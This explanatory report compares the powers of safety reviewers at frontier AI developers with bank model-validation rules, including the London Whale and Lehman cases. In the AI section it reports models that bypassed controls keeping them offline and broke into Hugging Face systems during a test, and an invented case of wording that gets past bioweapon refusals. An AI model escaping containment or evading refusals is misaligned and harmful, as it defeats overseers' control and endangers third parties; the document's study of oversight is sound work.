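# Binding veto and advisory recommendation: what power safety reviewers at AI developers hold over releases

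## What power a safety reviewer can hold over a release

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have staff who check whether a new model is safe enough to release. Many of these companies also publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to train, use or release a model. Twelve companies did so after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

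Safety reviewers' power over a release depends on the rules. Often they advise, and an executive or the board decides. A reviewer with more power could stop a launch, temporarily or permanently. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer. They use statistical models to grant loans and measure risk, and they employ validators to test a model independently of its builders and users. A bank can restrict or refuse the use of a model that fails.

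### One objection, four levels of power

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that can help a person with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon. To prevent this, the developer has made the model refuse such requests and added a monitoring system that flags users who keep trying. A week before the launch, the safety reviewer's testers find a way of wording requests that usually gets past the refusals, and the monitoring system takes two days to detect it. The reviewer concludes that the safeguards are inadequate.

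The case is invented, but its setting resembles a real one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff describe a model's safeguards in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that reviews evidence of risk. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones.

A reviewer who can only advise writes a memo recommending that the company postpone the launch or restrict the model to vetted customers. The chief executive reads it, decides that the attack takes more skill than a novice has, and launches on Monday. This breaks no rule, because the decision-maker may properly reject an advisory recommendation. The reviewer can only persuade, and how well that works may depend heavily on whether the chief executive trusts the reviewer. OpenAI gives its safety group this advisory role, and the chief executive,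 or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The text that sets this rule may be due for replacement. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August 2026 the company called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

If the chief executive also has a duty to reply to the reviewer in writing, they can still launch on Monday, but must first explain why the test result is wrong or why the company accepts the risk. It would be awkward to write that the real reason is a competitor's launch on Wednesday. A director or a regulator can later compare the reply with what happened. OpenAI has roughly half of this arrangement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company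 to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. But a justification of the release is not quite a reply to the reviewer, because a chief executive could make a decent general case for the model without mentioning the wording that defeats the refusals.

A hold stops Monday's launch until the company resolves the concern or a higher body, which the rules name in advance, lifts the hold. In the example, the engineers patch the refusals and the testers try again. If the attack now fails, the reviewer lets the launch go ahead, perhaps ten days late. If the chief executive thinks the reviewer is wrong, the dispute goes to the higher body, for instance a committee of the board. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's board has a committee that can, along with the full board, delay a release until it is satisfied. The chief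 executive has to convince the higher body, not just write a response as under a duty to reply, and the company loses money while the argument goes on. The strength of a hold depends on who can lift it. If the chief executive alone can do so, the hold is only a short delay.

The strongest power is a binding veto, which stops a release and which nobody in the company can override. The company may fix the model and resubmit it, but the reviewer decides whether the fix is good enough. A model that the reviewer never approves cannot be released, even if the reviewer is mistaken.

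Companies would find it hard to create a veto that their boards could not withdraw, even if they wanted one, since a board that grants a power by policy can usually withdraw it the same way. Anthropic (2026) describes its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary, and brought three new versions of it into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A veto that a board cannot remove probably needs support from outside the company, such as a law or a contract. A veto could also weaken review, because a company will choose the reviewer with the veto in mind and may prefer someone who seldom finds a problem. A sharper reviewer who has to rely on persuasion might catch more problems.

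Leaders who want to launch anyway can override the reviewer or bypass the review. An override is a decision to proceed despite the reviewer's objection, made by someone with the authority to do so. Examples are a chief executive who launches after reading the reviewer's critical memo, or a board committee that lifts a hold before the problem is fixed. A bypass is proceeding without the review that the rules require. The chief executive might launch before the testers have finished, or relabel the model as a minor update that needs no review. A binding veto rules out overrides but does not by itself prevent bypasses, so a company with a strict veto and loose rules about what needs review could end up stopping very few releases.

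### The people involved and the three decisions

At an AI developer, engineers and product teams build the model and generally want to release it. Reviewers examine the model, executives weigh the review against the company's other goals, and the board supervises the executives. These roles can overlap. OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as a group of company leaders, and the company's leadership appoints its members, so reviewers there are less separate from executives than a bank's validators are from its trading desk.

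Reviewers can also come from outside. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, had begun to assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. Working inside a company does not by itself give an assessor power over its launches. Legislators and regulators also have authority from outside, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

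A safety reviewer may have the power to object to any of three decisions: whether to train a model (or go on training it), whether to let staff use it, and whether to release it outside the company. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, separates the same three decisions in a template framework for developers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly organises the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

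A model can cause serious harm before it is released. Once OpenAI's staff use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reported that most of this was done by a research model that OpenAI had no plan to release. Even an absolute veto over releases would not have applied to that model.

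Some safety rules therefore apply before release. OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company must have adequate safeguards against severe harm before it deploys a model at the High level, and during development if the model reaches Critical, even if it does not plan to release the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the developer can protect against it. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued for requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from trial and feedback.

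Developers have stopped work at these earlier stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed in new ways during limited use by staff. The company paused access to it. Its earlier tests had missed these failures, so a reviewer whose power ended at approval could not have acted on them. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model reached the internet through a misconfigured system.

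OpenAI describes these pauses as its own choices ("we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling"). They are good evidence that a developer can stop at each stage when its leaders want to, but weak evidence about what happens when leaders disagree with a reviewer who wants to stop.

### Five questions to ask of any such power

Reviewers' powers can differ even when they have the same name. Two companies may both let their reviewers place a "hold" on a release, but at one of them the chief executive can lift it informally. Five questions help identify these differences.

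| Question | An answer that leaves the reviewer weak | An answer that makes the reviewer strong |
|---|---|---|
| What does the power cover? | Release only, for a short list of risks | Training, internal use and release, for any severe risk |
| Who can trigger it? | Only the head of the review group, or a majority | Any one qualified reviewer |
| What happens if the reviewer says nothing? | The launch goes ahead | The launch waits |
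| Who can lift the objection? | The executive who wants to launch | Only the reviewer, or a body independent of that executive |
| What record is left? | None, or a private note | The objection, the reply and the decision, open to someone outside management |

Coverage includes the kinds of risk a reviewer can consider, as well as the three decisions. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI handles persuasion under other policies, so a reviewer who feared that a model would manipulate voters would have to raise the concern outside the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, though otherwise advisory, makes the final decision on whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. It could use this power if a chief executive wanted to classify a new model as a minor update.

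As for the trigger, suppose the reviewer in the example sits on a committee of seven and the other six have no concerns. At OpenAI, the group's chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one worried member cannot commit the group to an objection. A rule that lets any single member object on the group's behalf would stop more launches, both dangerous and harmless.

Release rules need to cover what happens when a reviewer hasn't responded, because reviewers run late and a week is not long. A company that treats silence as consent can obtain consent by leaving too little time for the tests. But if a launch can't go ahead without a response, a reviewer can delay it indefinitely by doing nothing. OpenAI prevents such delays by letting its leaders decide without its safety advisory group's participation, and says the group cannot "filibuster".

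Some designs fall between a binding veto and an advisory recommendation. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a fixed waiting period. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of one exact version of the model. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing for the first ten days, a period that might later be extended to ninety. If reviewers said nothing, other uses would be blocked until the period ended and allowed afterwards, and neither side would gain by stalling. The wait would not apply to training, partly because blocking training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

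The four levels differ most sharply in who can lift an objection. Under either kind of advice, nobody needs to lift it, because the chief executive can go ahead anyway. Under a hold, a named higher body can lift it, and under a binding veto, only the reviewer can. Emergencies complicate this, because a new model may be the best remedy for damage that an older one is doing. annawang would let the auditor, but not the developer, clear one named version early for use against one specific incident. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission.

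Without a record, outsiders cannot distinguish a launch that overrode an objection from one to which nobody objected. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that reach its advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Someone also has to check that the record is complete. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists release gates, escalation and override controls among what a company's own auditors could examine.

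### Effective challenge, and why influence is the hard part

Bank regulators judge this kind of review by whether it provides "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, competent people with enough influence to get changes made. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, sets three conditions for it. Reviewers need the right incentives, which is easier when they work apart from the people who build the model. They need the competence to find the model's faults. They also need enough influence that someone acts on what they find, and this can come from formal authority, standing in the organisation or the support of senior management. The standard does not bind frontier developers, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI even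 at banks, so it can serve only as a comparison. Influence is the condition in dispute because only influence changes between the four levels of power. A tester with the same salary and skills will find the same hole in a model's refusals whether the company has granted a veto or a right to send memos. A trusted adviser may have plenty of influence without formal authority, so by this standard advice could be enough. But the chief executive can stop listening to an adviser, and may well do so on the launch where the reviewer's objection matters most.

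## How bank guidance lets reviewers restrict or reject a model

For fifteen years American banks organised their model reviews around SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The FDIC adopted it in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to bank chief executives. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and looser. The 2011 version is still worth reading closely because it is more specific than its successor about who can stop a model, and because banks built their internal policies around it.

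### What reviewers could do under SR 11-7

SR 11-7 did not call for validators to be completely independent. The agencies thought separate reporting lines helped, but preferred to judge independence by actions and outcomes. They allowed developers to do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. They were more wary of relying on a model's users. A trading desk may know its pricing model well, but the FDIC observed that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them.

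Under the guidance, validators should have "explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to elevate their findings". The validator of a mortgage model can therefore demand an explanation from the team that built it and, if the answer is poor, take the matter to a senior manager. Neither step blocks the model by itself, so the agencies relied on the validators' superiors, who should have enough influence or stature to get faults fixed promptly and properly. The same finding might lead to changes at a bank with a powerful chief risk officer but be ignored at one where model review has little standing.

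Suppose the validator finds that the mortgage model underestimates losses when house prices fall, because its data come from years when prices rose. This is presumably a significant deficiency, and under SR 11-7 "use of the model should not be allowed" until the bank resolves it. The bank may instead allow use under very tight constraints, perhaps only for small loans and with an extra margin on every loss estimate. If the fault is too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model.

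These passive sentences leave out who refuses. Seven pages later, the part on governance names a group: "Control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models". Control staff measure and limit the risk that business units take on. They also manage the validation process and report its findings to senior management. A bank can give these duties to individuals, committees or both. The business unit still owns the model and is responsible for how it is used.

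No clause in the guidance expressly gives control staff, or anyone else, the power to reject a model permanently. However, a restriction that permits no use of the model would have the same effect.

Control staff may also temporarily waive the usual validation procedures, subject to controls such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use in the meantime. A new kind of loan is a clear case for a waiver because there is no history of defaults to compare with the model's forecasts. When a lack of data prevents the necessary validation before first use, the bank should record that, tell users and senior management, and add other controls to compensate for the uncertainty.

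A business unit that wants an exception to use an unvalidated model has to ask the same staff who could restrict the model. If it starts using the model without permission, it has bypassed the review. The bank's model inventory should list exceptions to policy as well as restrictions on use.

Internal auditors then examine the whole process. They check whether validations happen on time, whether the model inventory is complete, and whether the bank sets and monitors limits on model use effectively. They also assess whether validators are objective and competent, and whether they have the standing and incentives to report faults. Auditors do not repeat the validation, and an auditor who has done validation work should stay out of the overall assessment. Auditors report their findings to the board or its delegate, so directors may learn that a head of lending has ignored a limit or that control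 staff have renewed a temporary exception year after year.

### Why no single validator holds a veto

The OCC explained how it read these clauses in *Model Risk Management*, a booklet for its examiners that a bulletin of the same title later rescinded. The agency equated control staff with independent risk management, the second of three "lines of defense" at many banks. Business units take the risks, independent risk management checks the business units, and internal audit checks both. On this reading, validators work in the department that can restrict a model, but they don't hold that power individually. A validator who wants to stop the mortgage model has to persuade their own superiors first.

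Other passages in the booklet imply that an individual validator has no veto and can be overruled. People who provide effective challenge should be able to "recommend appropriate actions" and escalation, which describes an advisory role. At small banks, one manager may oversee both the developers and the validators. The OCC suggested that such a bank could have a management committee vote on disagreements between the two groups. If the manager sat on the committee, they would typically not take part. More generally, independent risk management reports its differences of opinion with business units to senior management and the board.

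Each bank's policy determines who can restrict or reject a model. Under SR 11-7, the board or its delegates approve that policy and review it every year, and the OCC listed "authorities to restrict model usage" as something the policy might include. A bank could give this authority to its head of model risk alone or to a committee that includes lenders.

The arrangement most resembles a hold. A restriction lasts "until those issues are resolved", so on a strict reading only a repair can end it. But SR 11-7 does not specify who decides whether a repair is good enough or who may lift a restriction early, and it does not forbid a chief executive from doing so. The OCC's committee vote suggests that regulators accepted a looser reading, at least for small banks, in which managers could overrule the validator.

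SR 11-7 was also guidance, not law, and almost every clause in it uses the word "should". It had force mainly because examiners used it. The OCC told them to assess how much explicit authority, stature and support from senior managers the people providing effective challenge had. A bank that expected an examiner to ask about this had good reason to put that authority in writing. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Orrick, credits the 2011 guidance with driving substantial spending on compliance, including on the organisation of model review. It also reports complaints from the industry, and comments from the OCC, that the guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small local banks.

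### What the 2026 replacement keeps and drops

In response to those complaints, SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge as a principle but drops most of the clauses on how banks should give reviewers power.

| Subject | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Objective, informed people who can "produce appropriate changes" | Objective experts with the standing and influence "to effect any change" |
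| Validators' authority | Explicit authority to challenge and to elevate findings | No such clause |
| Power to restrict use | Control staff should have it | No such clause |
| Serious faults | No use, or use under very tight constraints, until resolved; rejection if beyond repair | The bank generally considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model |
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with controls such as deadlines and limits on use | Possible in circumstances such as an urgent business need, with notice to those affected and appropriate controls |
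| Independence | Judged by outcomes; separate reporting lines and suitable pay can support it | Needed for objectivity, but rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
| Board of directors | The board or its delegates approve policies and review them yearly | No mention of the board's role |
| Internal audit | A detailed list of checks, with findings reported to the board | Where it takes part, generally evaluates whether practices are rigorous and effective |
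| Banks in view | In the FDIC's version, mainly those with at least $1 billion in assets | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside the scope |
| Non-compliance | No statement | Will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism |

SR 26-2 describes the influence a reviewer should have, but no clause turns that influence into a power to restrict or stop a model. Its wording of effective challenge may still look stronger than the 2011 wording, because "any change" would seem to include withdrawing a model, whereas "appropriate changes" leaves room to argue about what is appropriate. A validator who wanted to restrict the mortgage model could cite a sentence in the 2011 text that authorised control staff to do so, but under the 2026 text can only argue that a reviewer with proper influence would have been able to stop it. Orrick similarly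 notes that the guidance on independence has moved away from the earlier detail on reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers.

The provision on urgent use probably weakens reviewers more. Validation still generally comes before first use, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies now accept that an urgent business need may require a bank to start sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. SR 11-7 also allowed early use, but it gave control staff authority over temporary exceptions and suggested a timeline for completing validation. SR 26-2 does not specify who decides whether a need is urgent, and it suggests no deadline. A head of lending who wants a mortgage model by the end of the quarter could personally argue that the need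 is urgent, unless the bank's own policy prevents it.

The clause on non-compliance changes less than it may appear to, because the regulations it cites, which the agencies adopted in 2021, already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner could not fault a bank simply because nobody there has the authority to restrict models, but the agencies could act if the bank then lost a great deal of money on a model that its validators had condemned. They would need to show unsafe practice or a breach of law, and the new text gives them fewer specifics to judge the bank against.

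SR 26-2 does not require banks to take powers away from their reviewers, and a bank can keep the old clauses in its policy. Orrick suggests, though, that it may be prudent for banks to revisit policies built around the older text, including requirements for structural independence. Banks' practices may therefore vary more than before, and it will be harder to tell from the federal guidance what a particular validator can do.

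SR 26-2 still covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as one that scores loan applications. It excludes generative models, which produce text or images, and agentic models, which carry out tasks on their own, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's general risk management should guide the controls for these models. SR 26-2 therefore gives banks no direction on who may switch off a customer-facing chatbot. In the April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models.

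### Who may refuse a model in Britain and Canada

British and Canadian guidance is clearer than either American text about who makes the decision. In both countries, the validator recommends and someone else approves.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in *SS1/23* (2023). They took effect on 17 May 2024 and cover firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Unlike SR 26-2, they apply whatever technology a model uses. In April 2026, the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) changed only an introductory paragraph of *SS1/23*.

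Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, validators send their recommendation to a "model approval authority", which may be a committee or an individual. The authority makes the decision, but should ensure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations for repairing or redeveloping the model. Validators need enough standing to provide effective challenge, and access to the board or its committees if they have concerns. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole framework, including making sure that effective challenge takes place.

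The British wording on restrictions is milder than that of SR 11-7. When validators find significant deficiencies, a firm "should consider" restrictions, which can include a ban on using the model for specific purposes. The 2011 American text called for no use or tightly constrained use. The PRA is stricter about using models without approval. It counts the use of an unapproved or unvalidated model as an exception. For important models, such exceptions should be temporary, have the support of senior management and come with adjustments to the model's output.

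The new text of *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks, and it covers AI. It defines the model reviewer and the model approver as separate roles. The reviewer reports findings to the approver and recommends whether to approve the model. The approver is often a model risk committee or a senior management body, and riskier models need approval at a higher level.

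An approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them. OSFI also allows approval if the "model stakeholder group" justifies using the model despite its weaknesses. OSFI defines this group to include the model's owner, developer and users as well as its reviewer, so the people who want the model could supply much of the justification. OSFI also confirmed, in a letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, that institutions may have an exceptions policy for limited and specific uses before validation is complete.

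In these two systems, a validator's refusal is formally an advisory recommendation. It still matters because the model can't be used until the approver approves it or someone obtains an exception. The validator's influence depends a good deal on who the approver is. A head of lending would find it easier to win over an approval committee made up mostly of lenders than one chaired by the chief risk officer.

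### One model's passage through a bank

A bank's records on each model show how these powers work from day to day. *Model Risk Framework for Medium-Sized and Small Banks*, from the American bankers' association ProSight, describes these records for banks that are still building up their model reviews. It dates from July 2025, when SR 11-7 was in force. For example, a mid-sized bank that follows it might want a model that approves or declines car loan applications without a loan officer.

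ProSight would have the bank's model risk staff meet the lending managers before anyone starts building. The model gets an identification number and is listed in the inventory with the status "development". The bank rates it as high-risk because it will make credit decisions across a large portfolio, so it needs more frequent validation, perhaps every year. Early involvement helps the reviewers because a design on paper is easier to question than a finished model that the lending department has already put in its budget.

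When the model is ready, a validator goes through the documentation with the developers, tests the reasoning and the results, reviews the plan for monitoring the model in use, and writes a report. In this case the model sorts salaried applicants well but does badly with the self-employed, because the data contain few of them. ProSight's inventory has separate fields for validation status, approval conditions and limitations on use, so the bank can approve a model with conditions or limits. The entry might record that the bank can use this model only for salaried applicants and must retrain it within six months. If the fault affected every applicant, the bank could leave the model in development or drop it.

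The head of car lending objects, because a third of the customers are self-employed. ProSight recommends a procedure for taking such disputes to the management risk committee, which should have "ultimate decision-making authority". The committee should include people from both the risk and business sides of the bank, and ideally the model risk manager. It can keep the validator's limit, loosen it or remove it. Removing it overrides the validator and allows the bank to use the model for everyone.

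The lending department might also ask to start using a model before the review is over. ProSight's sample policy requires a bank to validate every model before first use, with "limited and time-constrained exceptions", and the inventory has a field for them. JPMorgan Chase, one of the largest banks, also allows exceptions. *Fair value measurement*, a note in its annual report, describes its rules for models that value financial instruments without a quoted price. The bank's Model Risk Governance and Review group reviews and approves new models, and material changes to old ones, before they go into operation. British and Canadian regulators instead assign approval to a separate approver. In certain circumstances, an exception can let JPMorgan's staff use a model before the group has reviewed or approved it. In its sentence on exceptions, JPMorgan does not say who grants them. The group may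 also require a model's user to take appropriate action.

Once the car-loan model is in use, its status changes and its owner monitors it under a plan that the validators have approved. In ProSight's example, a credit model was 90% accurate in tests on past data. If its accuracy later fell to between 75% and 80%, the bank would mark it amber or red, depending on how much error the bank tolerates. Each colour should have written consequences, and the worst results for the riskiest models should be reported to the board. Loan officers may also set the model's decisions aside, which bank guidance calls an "override" (here of the model, not of a reviewer). Under SR 11-7, a high rate of overrides was often a sign that the model needed revision.

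The validator who lost the argument over self-employed applicants may be able to reopen it at this stage. If those customers default more often than the model predicted and its accuracy falls into the red range, the case can go back to the committee with evidence that did not exist at approval. The committee could then restore the limit, order a new model or retire the old one. If it retires the model, the inventory records the date and the reasons.

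## What happened when bank risk reviewers objected

Banks keep their model reviews confidential, so outsiders mostly learn how a reviewer's power worked after a loss large enough to bring in investigators. Two American cases have long public records. In 2012 a review group at JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty model, though it had the power to withhold approval. At Lehman Brothers, in the years before its collapse in September 2008, executives exceeded or raised the bank's risk limits. Both cases became public because they ended badly, so they are poor evidence of how often such powers fail.

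### How JPMorgan approved the "London Whale" model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion at the end of 2011. The office held the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of derivatives whose value depended on how likely companies were to default. Bruno Iksil, a trader in London, took such large positions in it that rivals called him the London Whale. Senior managers had asked the office to reduce the capital its investments tied up. Instead, the traders tripled the portfolio in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion of contracts after subtracting offsetting positions.

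A task force of JPMorgan managers published an account of the affair in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a longer one that March.

JPMorgan measured the danger partly by 95% value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In mid-January the office's trades pushed the VaR for the whole bank above its $125 million limit. The traders thought the existing VaR model exaggerated their risk, and an analyst who worked with them was already building a replacement.

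On 23 January Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved an increase in the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. According to JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update*, a presentation from July 2012, management did this "in anticipation of lower VaR" from the new model. The reviewers had not yet approved that model. If they refused, the bank could be over its limit again within days, once the increase expired.

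The reviewers belonged to the Model Review Group, which was independent of the traders and had to approve the model before the investment office could use it. Staff in that office pressed the group to finish. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result, and thought they may have become more willing to overlook flaws in how the model ran.

The reviewers did notice a serious flaw in how the office calculated its VaR. It copied data by hand from one spreadsheet to another, which they called "error prone", as the finance magazine CFO reported. The analyst had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he got. Yet the reviewers required only limited back-testing (checking a model's estimates against past gains and losses). They also never compared the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that a more sophisticated model would be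 more accurate. That comparison would have prompted them to ask why the new model showed half as much risk for the same trades.

On 30 January the group approved the model for use from the 27th and gave the office a list of actions to complete, including automating the spreadsheets. The new model lowered the office's VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million, without any comparable cut in the positions.

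By the spring the office had still not automated the calculation, and the approval remained in force. When losses mounted, the bank examined the model again and found an arithmetic mistake. The spreadsheet should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which gives half the right answer. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, should have counted as a move of about 9.5% but counted as about 4.8%. The task force thought this probably halved the model's measured volatility, though it could not say how much the mistake lowered the final VaR.

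The office's managers ordered the traders to curtail trading on 23 March, but by then the traders had built up the vast majority of the positions. On 10 May the bank announced that it had gone back to the old model, and it restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

### Why the power to refuse did not stop the model

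The Model Review Group could have held the model back but chose to let it through, without being overridden or bypassed. SR 11-7's restrictions on models with significant deficiencies were then nine months old, but reviewers have to judge which deficiencies are significant. Once the group had listed the manual spreadsheets as a problem to fix later, the guidance did not clearly require the bank to stop using the model.

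The conditions were also weak, because the office lost nothing by leaving the automation undone. If the approval had lapsed on a fixed date, the traders would have had to return to the reviewers, for example in March, when the portfolio was already losing money.

More formal authority would not have helped the reviewers find the mistake in the spreadsheet or made them compare the two models. They needed more time and more suspicion. In the terms of effective challenge, competence and influence are hard to separate in this case. The reviewers had influence on paper, so the failure can look like one of competence alone. But they reviewed the model less thoroughly partly because people who wanted it were pressing them, and a group with more standing might have felt able to take another month.

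A refusal might not have prevented the loss either. Under the old model the office would have stayed above its limit, and management had just shown it was willing to raise a limit. Staff also had other warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits between January and April. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* describes breaches of limits within the office during the first quarter as "Addressed within CIO", which means they were left to the unit taking the risk. In late February a separate risk measure put the portfolio's possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual figure, but the office's own chief market risk officer thought the numbers looked like "garbage".

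The people who should have acted on these warnings were poorly placed to do so. CFO reported that the task force found the office's risk committee met infrequently and some risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The office's chief risk officer, appointed in early 2012, was still learning the job while the traders built the position.

Still, a refusal would have forced Dimon either to raise the limit again or to order the traders to cut their positions, knowing that VaR was $132 million. Because of the approval, he did not have to decide. Senior managers did review the investment office in February, but they discussed the portfolio only briefly, and the office assured them that it was well positioned.

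Bank examiners could have been another check. JPMorgan told the OCC in January 2012 that the bank had exceeded its VaR limit and that a new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%. The Senate subcommittee found that the OCC's examiners did not question this at the time. The OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to fix its controls in January 2013, long after the traders had stopped trading.

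### How Lehman treated its limits

Lehman's risk managers mostly worked with limits rather than model approvals. A limit resembles a standing refusal because it sets in advance how much risk traders may take. Lehman had the staff to monitor its limits. By 2008 its risk division had roughly 450 professionals, including some in each of the firm's trading centres.

In 2006 Lehman began to keep more commercial property, risky corporate loans and other investments on its own books, instead of selling most of them as it had before. These were hard to sell in a falling market. After Lehman collapsed, a bankruptcy court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. He concluded that Lehman had "repeatedly exceeded its own internal risk limits and controls" (quoted in CNNMoney, 2010).

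Lehman's most important risk limit set roughly how much the whole firm was prepared to lose in a year. Lehman raised it from $2.3 billion for 2006 to $3.3 billion for 2007 and then to $4 billion for 2008, according to *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010). Courthouse News, reporting on a congressional hearing at which Valukas testified, wrote that by his account the firm kept exceeding its limits and responded by raising them. Like JPMorgan's new model, a higher limit made positions that had been too risky acceptable without anyone having to sell them.

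Lehman sometimes exceeded a limit without raising it first. It also had a limit on how much it could commit to any single deal, but on 24 of its largest high-yield deals it committed about $10 billion more in total than that limit would have allowed, according to a study that Valukas cited. Executives treated such limits as guidance that they could set aside for a deal they wanted.

The measurements behind the limits were also unreliable. According to the training firm Financial Training Partners, which drew on the investigation, management left out some of the largest risks when it calculated how much of the limit it had used. Lehman's stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe market fall, omitted much of its commercial property and private equity even as those holdings grew. When the official figures did not show a breach, risk managers had little basis to object.

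In 2007 Madelyn Antoncic, Lehman's chief risk officer, resisted an increase in the firm's appetite for risk. In the third quarter of that year Lehman replaced her with its chief financial officer, Chris O'Meara, who had no background in risk management, according to Financial Training Partners. Michael Gelband, who ran the firm's bond business and had also resisted taking more risk, had left that May. The timing does not prove why either of them left, but the remaining risk managers could see that two senior people had argued for caution and that both had lost or left their jobs. Unlike JPMorgan's case, Antoncic's shows that a chief risk officer has only advisory power if executives can ignore her objections and replace her, even if the firm's policy calls its limits binding.

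In his statement to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, Valukas (2010) criticised the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Lehman's outside supervisor, for knowingly accepting that Lehman was over its limits. Mary Schapiro, who became head of the SEC after the collapse, conceded at the hearing that the agency could have used more of its authority, and called its supervision programme understaffed and flawed in design. Valukas found no good legal claim against Lehman's executives for exceeding the limits, because American company law gives managers wide freedom to make business judgements that turn out badly. The limits were Lehman's own policy, and its leaders could depart from them.

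### Whether stronger risk managers make safer banks

Two failures are too few to show whether giving risk managers more power helps in general. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied this question across 74 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Their 2010 working paper, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, uses data they collected by hand from the companies' public filings.

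The researchers could not observe who won arguments inside a bank, so they measured the standing of its chief risk officer and the board's risk committee. They recorded whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also recorded how often the risk committee met and whether its independent members had experience in finance. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to combine these related measures into one score, the risk management index. A bank scored high if its chief risk officer earned nearly as much as the chief executive and its risk committee was experienced and met often.

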